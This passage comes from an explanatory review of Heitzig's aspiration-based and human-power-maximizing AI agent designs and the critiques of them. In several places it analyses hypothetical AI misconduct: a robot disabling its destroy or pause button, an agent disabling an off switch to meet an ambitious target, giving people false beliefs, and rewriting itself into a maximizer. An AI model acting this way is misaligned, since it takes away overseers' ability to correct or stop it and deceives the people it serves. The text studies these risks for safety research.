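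The recursion doesn't quite match the definition, because it also counts the agent's choice of action as disorder. Two buttons that do the same thing give a potential of log 2, even though the future is certain. A more serious problem is that people are part of the environment. If they are equally likely to do any of eight things next, that adds log 8 to the potential, and an agent could remove that amount by locking them in.

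The other criterion is divergence from a default policy, such as one learned from people. Unlike a quantilizer's base distribution, the default policy influences the agent's choice without limiting it. For each action *a*, the agent computes log(*p̂* / π⁰(*a*)) and adds the divergence it expects from later steps. π⁰(*a*) is the action's probability under the default policy, and *p̂* is a rough estimate of the agent's own probability of taking it, which the agent can't know before it has chosen its candidates. Dima and colleagues suggest setting *p̂* to 1/(*d* + 2), where *d* is the number of evaluation metrics. With one metric, *p̂* is 1/3, so an action that people take 30 percent of the time adds about 0.1, and one that they take one time in 1,000 adds 5.8.

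Disordering potential is easier to compute than the divergence because it doesn't depend on the aspiration, so the agent can work it out for all states before it starts. The divergence depends on what the agent will do later, which in turn depends on how its aspiration changes along the way. Both criteria need the transition probabilities, which an agent without a ready-made world model would have to learn.

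### Why the choice stays random

Even with good criteria, Heitzig's team doesn't want the agent to always take the action that looks safest. Any list of safety criteria probably leaves something out, which would make a combined safety loss another misspecified objective. For example, an agent could lower its disordering potential by locking people in. The team therefore proposes a softmin policy, which chooses each candidate action with probability proportional to exp(−β · loss). With β = 0 all candidates are equally likely, and a very large β amounts to strict minimization. If three candidates have losses of 0, 0.5 and 1, β = 2 gives them probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent.

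Heitzig's objection to quantilizers, that dangerous options may not be rare, also applies to softmin. If one safe action has loss 0, a hundred dangerous ones each have loss 1, and β = 2, the agent takes the safe action only 7 percent of the time. The team also suggests setting β automatically, so that the most likely action is always a fixed number of times as likely as the least likely one. If that number is 7.4 and there are two actions, the agent takes the worse one 12 percent of the time, whether it is slightly worse or disastrous.

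Filtering would reduce this risk. In the team's example, the agent keeps only the candidates whose loss on one criterion lies in the lowest tenth of the range, filters those by the next criterion, and uses softmin only for the last criterion. This also prevents a good score on one criterion from making up for a terrible score on another, which can happen when the agent adds the scores. But a strict filter brings the agent closer to minimizing again, and the team hasn't settled how much randomness is enough.

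### Measuring people's power

In an undated profile, Heitzig writes that he explored satisficing with several criteria and now works on formalizing human empowerment and disempowerment. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) makes people's power the agent's whole objective. Its measure concerns what people can do, whereas Turner's and Krakovna's concern what the agent can still do.

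Roughly, the measure counts the goals a person could attain, so the robot doesn't have to guess which goal the person has. For each possible goal, the robot estimates the probability that the person would attain it if they tried, allowing for habits, mistakes and wrong expectations. It squares these probabilities and adds them up to get *X*, and the person's power is log₂ *X* bits. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has *X* = 2 and one bit of power. If the choice is instead between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, then *X* = 4 × (½)² = 1 and the person has zero bits of power.

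The robot then combines every person's *X*ₕ into a single reward for each state, *U* = −(Σ 1/*X*ₕ)^η, with η slightly above 1. Low values of *X* weigh most heavily, so the reward favors helping the least powerful. Heitzig and Potham point out that no gain to one other person who already has at least one bit can offset taking away someone's last choice between two options. Gains to two other people can offset that loss, however. If three people have one bit each, the robot's reward rises when one of them drops to zero and the other two end up with more than two bits each.

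The robot uses these rewards to compute *Q*(*a*), the expected discounted sum of future *U* after action *a*, which is always negative. It takes each action with probability proportional to (−*Q*(*a*))^(−β). This is also a softmin policy, with log(−*Q*) as the loss. Heitzig and Potham used β = 5 in their experiment. With that value, a robot choosing between an action with *Q* = −1 and one with *Q* = −2 would take the first about 97 percent of the time.

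In the experiment, a locked door kept a simulated person from reaching a square on a small grid. The robot didn't know which square the person wanted. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. The objective can therefore produce helpful behaviour in a very simple world, but the experiment had only one person and little opportunity for harm.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive the form of the measure from a list of desired properties and leave further experiments to a companion paper. When a new parameter for uncertainty aversion is 1, the decision rule and the way they combine power over time are algebraically the same as before. In one of the simple situations they analyse, a person gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time and each step of delay reduces the goal's value by 1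 percent. According to their formula, a robot that obeys at once achieves 0.89 of the goal's full value on average. Asking for one confirmation raises this to 0.96, and asking for a second lowers it slightly, so the robot asks once.

Heitzig and Potham's analysis of off switches is less reassuring. In most cases the robot leaves its pause button working but disables the button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed. It may also disable the pause button if it thinks people depend heavily on the robot or would pause it often. They also expect that such a robot might sometimes give people false beliefs about one another when this helps those people attain their goals. Heitzig and Potham are not sure these effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when they increase human power as the robot measures it. But people would most need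 the off switch if that measure were faulty.

The measure also needs a world model that includes the right people and options. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, including Heitzig, November 2026) tested whether language models can write such a model from a description. For nine simple games, 134 of 135 generated models passed a strict technical check, but only 28 of those had the same structure as the reference model. The most common error was added structure. Some mismatches may be harmless, since a model can split one state into two without being wrong. But a robot that counts attainable goals could be misled if its model includes options that don't exist.

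### The power objective and the rule against maximizing

Heitzig's earlier working hypothesis rules out maximizing any function of the world, but not optimizing functions of the agent's own policy. The power-based robot is probably acceptable under a literal reading of this rule, because it never searches for and takes the single best action.

The power-based robot fits the reasons for the rule less well. A softmin policy minimizes expected loss minus a bonus for randomness, so what the agent optimizes still depends partly on the world. The same is true of softmin over safety criteria, but that agent has a separate task with a fixed target. The power-based robot has no target, and its objective always favors more human power. With a high β, it comes close to maximizing a proxy. Heitzig and Potham keep β finite because their measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power.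 They compare the resulting trade-off to the one in utility maximization.

Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper also mentions using human power as a constraint, which is closer to the aspiration-based design. An agent could pursue some other goal on the condition that long-term human power doesn't fall below its initial level. They warn that this condition may be impossible to satisfy, and they don't develop the idea. If the agent's task were also specified as an aspiration, it would have two constraints to satisfy and no quantity to maximize or minimize.

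## Arguments that such agents could still end up maximizing

An agent whose goal involves no maximum may still end up maximizing. Stuart Armstrong made the best-known argument for this in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). He argued that a satisficer able to edit its own code can meet its goal by turning itself into a maximizer. A maximizer's expected score is at least as high as a satisficer's, because a satisficer sometimes settles for a worse decision, though Armstrong makes an exception for a world in which others punish agents for being maximizers. If the satisficer's own plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple, the rewrite is the easier way to reach the required level.

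This shows that a satisficer would find the rewrite acceptable, which is weaker than wanting it. A commenter on Armstrong's post gave an example where nothing else is acceptable. Sally, a satisficer who needs an expected 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. Sally knows she would take the 9, because it is good enough, so she can expect only 8.5. As a maximizer, she would refuse the 9 and get 10, which would raise her expected total to 9, so she rewrites herself as one. She could avoid this by committing to a strategy before the toss, but the only strategy with an expected 9 is the maximizer's.

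Heitzig's agent wouldn't have Sally's problem. The game's feasibility interval runs from 8.5 to 9. If the agent aspires to 8.75 and wins the toss, its new aspiration is 9.5, halfway between 9 and 10, so it picks each prize with equal probability. It averages 8.75 without changing its code, and becoming a maximizer would make it miss its target. With an aspiration of 9, it would maximize from the start, because 9 is the highest average the game allows.

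Another commenter made a similar point about a satisficer whose goal is an expected number of paperclips between 8 and 11. Armstrong replied that such an agent is just a maximizer with a bounded utility function that equals 1 inside the range and 0 outside. By that standard, every agent is a maximizer, since any action maximizes some function. Heitzig's definition avoids this by counting an agent as a maximizer only if it searches for the maximum.

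A reader of *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* raised a related worry, that a powerful agent might try unreasonably hard to maximize its certainty of hitting the target, for example by counting its apples over and over. Heitzig answered that the agent aims for an average over many trials and does not try to raise the probability of getting exactly the right number. It therefore gains nothing by becoming 99.99 percent sure instead of 99 percent.

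### Hitting the target by gambling

An agent that cares only about the average could toss a coin once and then maximize or minimize throughout, as in the gamble between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

The agent could also toss a weighted coin at every step to choose between the most extreme actions. Heitzig's team notes that some weighting would give the right average, although it is unclear how to compute that weighting. Every action would be extreme, even though the Total over a long task might not be.

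Algorithm 1 is meant to avoid such gambles, but it doesn't rule them out. If "become a maximizer" were an available action, its feasibility interval would be a single point at the top of the range. The agent could then pick it as its over-achieving action, and "become a minimizer" as its under-achieving one. The team's models currently contain no such actions, because they treat the agent as separate from its environment. For the same reason, the proof that the agent meets its aspiration doesn't cover an agent that can rewrite itself.

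One of the team's criteria would discourage the gamble. It gives each action a loss equal to the squared distance between its action-aspiration and the current aspiration, divided by the squared width of the state's feasibility interval. Suppose the agent in the climate example can move the temperature up to 10 degrees above or below the target and has only three actions: become a maximizer, become a minimizer, or take a moderate action that keeps the target within reach. The first two each have a loss of 10²/20² = 0.25, and the moderate action has a loss of 0. If the agent draws its two candidates with a softmin policy, it gambles only when it draws both extreme actions, because it always takes a candidate that meets the target exactly. This happens about 14 percent of the time with β = 2 and about one time in 22,000 with β = 20.

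The protection therefore depends on how strictly the agent applies the criterion. The team doesn't want the agent to minimize this loss outright, partly because that could leave it too few actions to choose from when it applies other safety criteria.

### Getting others to maximize

An agent that never changes its own code could still build or hire a maximizer. Commenters on Armstrong's post considered this the more realistic danger, since building a resource-gathering helper is often an easy way to reach a goal, and the helper may keep going after the goal is met. One added that a self-replicating paperclip machine would be extremely dangerous even if it were far from being a maximizer. Armstrong agreed that a rule against unleashing "a maximiser or something similar" would be very tricky to program.

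An exact target guards against a maximizing helper only if the helper maximizes the same metric during the same task. If the apple robot hires a buyer who gets as many apples as possible, it overshoots. But it could hire a buyer who delivers exactly three apples at the lowest possible price, whatever that does to the seller. This meets the aspiration, which doesn't cover price. The Total also excludes anything that happens after the task ends, so a helper that carries on afterwards doesn't affect it.

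Heitzig's team recognizes the problem and links it to reflective stability, which means that an agent would not build a different kind of agent or replace itself with one. The team mentions a possible additional rule, "do not cause maximization by other agents", but leaves it outside the project's scope. To follow such a rule, an agent would have to recognize maximizers and predict which of its actions lead to one.

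Heitzig's team envisages agents that give subtasks to other agents, each with its own aspiration, such as spending no more than five minutes waiting at one merchant. Delegating this way doesn't introduce a maximizer if every agent in the chain is aspiration-based. The risk comes from people, companies and AI systems outside the chain.

### Maximizing after clipping

Algorithm 1 sometimes makes the agent maximize, because clipping can move the aspiration to an endpoint of an action's feasibility interval. Suppose the aspiration is 4.5 and the agent has two actions, *a* with the interval 2 to 4 and *b* with the interval 5 to 6. The action-aspirations are 4 and 5, so the agent takes each action with probability 1/2. For the rest of the task, it behaves like a maximizer if it took *a*, because 4 is the most it can still achieve, and like a minimizer if it took *b*, because 5 is the least.

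An aspiration at the top of one interval moves to the top of the next, and only actions with the highest possible expected Total can meet it. From then on, safety criteria can affect the agent's choice only if several actions tie for that maximum.

The danger depends on the task. When the apple robot walks to the market with an aspiration of 3, it has to minimize, which only means buying one pack. Clipping is less likely early in a task, when many actions usually keep the target within reach. Near the end, only one action, or none, may do so, but the agent then has less time to do something drastic. The worst case is probably an early decision whose options lead only to very high or very low Totals.

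As a remedy, the team suggests defining the intervals with two reference policies more moderate than the maximizer and the minimizer. Suppose these policies give 2.5 to 3.5 after *a* and 5.2 to 5.8 after *b*. The aspiration of 4.5 then becomes 3.5 after *a* or 5.2 after *b*, and the agent takes *b* with probability (4.5 − 3.5)/(5.2 − 3.5), or about 59 percent. The average is still 4.5, and the agent no longer needs an extreme result after either action. But its results vary more, and it can no longer guarantee the most ambitious targets. Someone also has to find reference policies that are actually moderate.

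Another option is to rescale the aspiration instead of clipping it, so that it has the same relative position in every action's interval. The team rejected this because it adds needless randomness. If an agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and wants one apple in total, rescaling makes it toss a coin on both days. It ends up with no apples a quarter of the time and two apples another quarter, although it could have bought exactly one every time.

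### Agents that learned to overshoot

The guarantee also assumes that the agent knows what is feasible. In the project's 2023 experiments, agents had to learn this by trial and error, and some maximized because they underestimated what they could achieve. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* describes these experiments, which were part of a two-month internship supervised by Heitzig. The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the future reward that follows each action, and a neural-network version of it. They were tested on a repeated choice between options with noisy rewards, like slot machines, and in two small grid worlds, one of them a boat race. Rewards were scaled so that a maximizer would get 1.

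At each step, the simplest agent aimed for a fixed fraction λ of the way from the lowest to the highest estimated value, with no overall target. With λ below 1, it doesn't maximize, but it may come close enough to try to exploit flaws in the reward. The total reward was also hard to predict from λ, since it rose linearly in the arms task and roughly quadratically in the boat race.

The next agents had a target for the whole episode and updated it in one of two ways. A "hard update" subtracts each reward from the target, which can make the target impossible to meet. For example, an agent with a target of 10 that receives 15 by luck would then have to lose 5. "Aspiration rescaling", an early relative of Algorithm 1, avoids this by keeping the target inside the estimated feasible range.

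Rescaling worked worse in practice. In the arms task, agents began each episode with maximizing actions and overshot, whatever their target. Their estimates of future reward were too low, so an ordinary target seemed to require maximizing. Later in training, they learned to bring the average down by avoiding reward near the end of each episode. The team widened the estimated range by a margin to correct for the low estimates, but early in training the estimates were still very low and pushed the agents towards maximizing.

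An ordinary Q-learning maximizer can tolerate errors in its value estimates, since it only needs to know which action is best. An agent that uses hard updates can often recover from overshooting if it can stop collecting reward. An agent that uses rescaling needs accurate estimates, because it uses them to calculate where its target lies between the lowest and highest values it could get.

Learning the upper and lower estimates separately helped. In the arms task and the boat race, the estimates were still too low after 100,000 training steps, but after a million steps rescaling performed as well as hard updates. Rescaling still did poorly in the other grid world. The intern suspected that the policies used for the two estimates had explored different parts of the grid, but had not tested this.

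These are small experiments, and better training might solve the problem. But a planning agent with a wrong model could make the same mistake. Suppose a robot wants six apples, and its model has three apples in each pack when the packs at the market hold six. The robot will buy two packs, the most it can buy, and come home with twelve apples.

Today's leading AI models are further from Heitzig's design than these learning agents were. They are trained neural networks with no separate, hard-coded rule for choosing actions. A user can ask one for about 20 apples, but Heitzig's guarantee doesn't apply to how the model gets them.

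### Obstacles to a bounded goal

An AI with a bounded but enormous paperclip target can still come into conflict with people, which a commenter on Heitzig's first post considered the main problem. The AI may expect people to shut it down when they learn of its goal. The surest way to get the paperclips made could then be to remove people's ability to interfere.

This argument applies most strongly to an agent that seeks certainty. Suppose a factory AI can make up to 100 paperclips, and there is a 20 percent chance that people will switch it off before it starts. Its feasibility interval is 0 to 80 if it leaves the switch alone and 0 to 100 if it disables the switch. It can meet an aspiration of 60 on average without disabling the switch, by making 75 paperclips whenever it gets to run. Algorithm 1 is indifferent between the two actions, so a safety criterion can favour leaving the switch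 alone, although a softmin policy might still disable it some of the time.

With an aspiration of 90, the AI disables the switch for certain under Algorithm 1, because only that action lets it still reach 90 on average. The same could happen if a user asked for a 99.9 percent chance of success, which the team's framework allows as a goal. A bounded goal thus gives an agent a reason to remove obstacles when the goal is ambitious relative to what the agent can achieve with them in place.

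Heitzig replies that an AI's goals come, directly or indirectly, from tasks that authorized people give it, so a conflict with the AI is ultimately a conflict between people. For the most powerful systems, he suggests that a human jury might have to approve the AI's plans. He expects the jury to reject almost all maximization goals and accept almost nothing but aspirations. The jury would help with openly excessive tasks, but it would also have to notice when a modest-sounding task requires disabling a switch.

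### Turner's theorem and Heitzig's reply

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows mathematically that the tendency to seek power depends on whether a decision rule is retargetable, not on whether it maximizes. A rule is retargetable if a change of goal can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

Their example uses the video game Pac-Man, in which the player can die at once or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Surviving counts as keeping power because it leaves more options open. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. A maximizer survives in the four cases where a fruit is worth 10. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 is certain to survive in two cases and has a 50% chance of surviving in the other four, so it is never more likely to die than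 to survive.

Heitzig accepts that such arguments apply to maximizers, satisficers and quantilizers, but he doubts Turner's broader claim that they apply to every rule based on expected utility. He had seen no formal proof of that claim. The reasoning looked to him like a counting argument with the tacit assumption that a policy is chosen uniformly at random from some set, which isn't how his agent chooses.

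This reply misreads the theorem, which counts rearranged goals rather than policies. In their appendix, Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for any rule whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. If the powerful options contain *n* copies of the less powerful ones, then for any goal, the rearrangements that favour the powerful options outnumber those that favour the less powerful ones by at least *n* to 1. The theorem applies even to agents that choose nothing at random, such as a maximizer or an agent that always picks the option closest to a target.

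Heitzig may nevertheless be right that the theorem doesn't cover his full design. An agent with safety criteria can treat two plans differently even if they have the same expected Total, which violates the theorem's condition. The table adds a cautious satisficer to the Pac-Man example. This agent also accepts any outcome worth at least 3, but chooses the acceptable outcome that leaves it with the least power.

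| Utility of dying | Assignments | Maximizer | Random satisficer | Cautious satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Dies | Even odds | Dies |
| 5 | 2 | Survives | Even odds | Dies |
| 0 | 2 | Survives | Survives | Survives |

The cautious satisficer gives up its power in four of the six cases, which reverses the maximizer's tendency. But this reversal happens only if more than one outcome meets its goal. If it needs a utility of at least 8, only the outcome worth 10 is acceptable, and it survives in the same four cases as the maximizer.

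Quantilizers may also avoid the paper's result more easily than Heitzig concedes, because the result assumes a uniform base distribution. A distribution based on human behaviour could favour options that give the agent less power.

The theorem is also weaker evidence of danger than the paper's title suggests. It treats all rearrangements of a goal alike, whereas people choose tasks for particular reasons, and surviving in Pac-Man is very different from taking power from people. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove that people will build AI that seeks power over the world. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that such theorems don't establish what the case for existential risk from AI needs.

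To address power-seeking, Heitzig proposes measuring the agent's power at each step and using the result as a safety criterion. Counting all the states an agent could reach may take too long in a complex world, but he thinks it might be good enough to approximate the possible futures with bell curves and calculate how far apart they lie.
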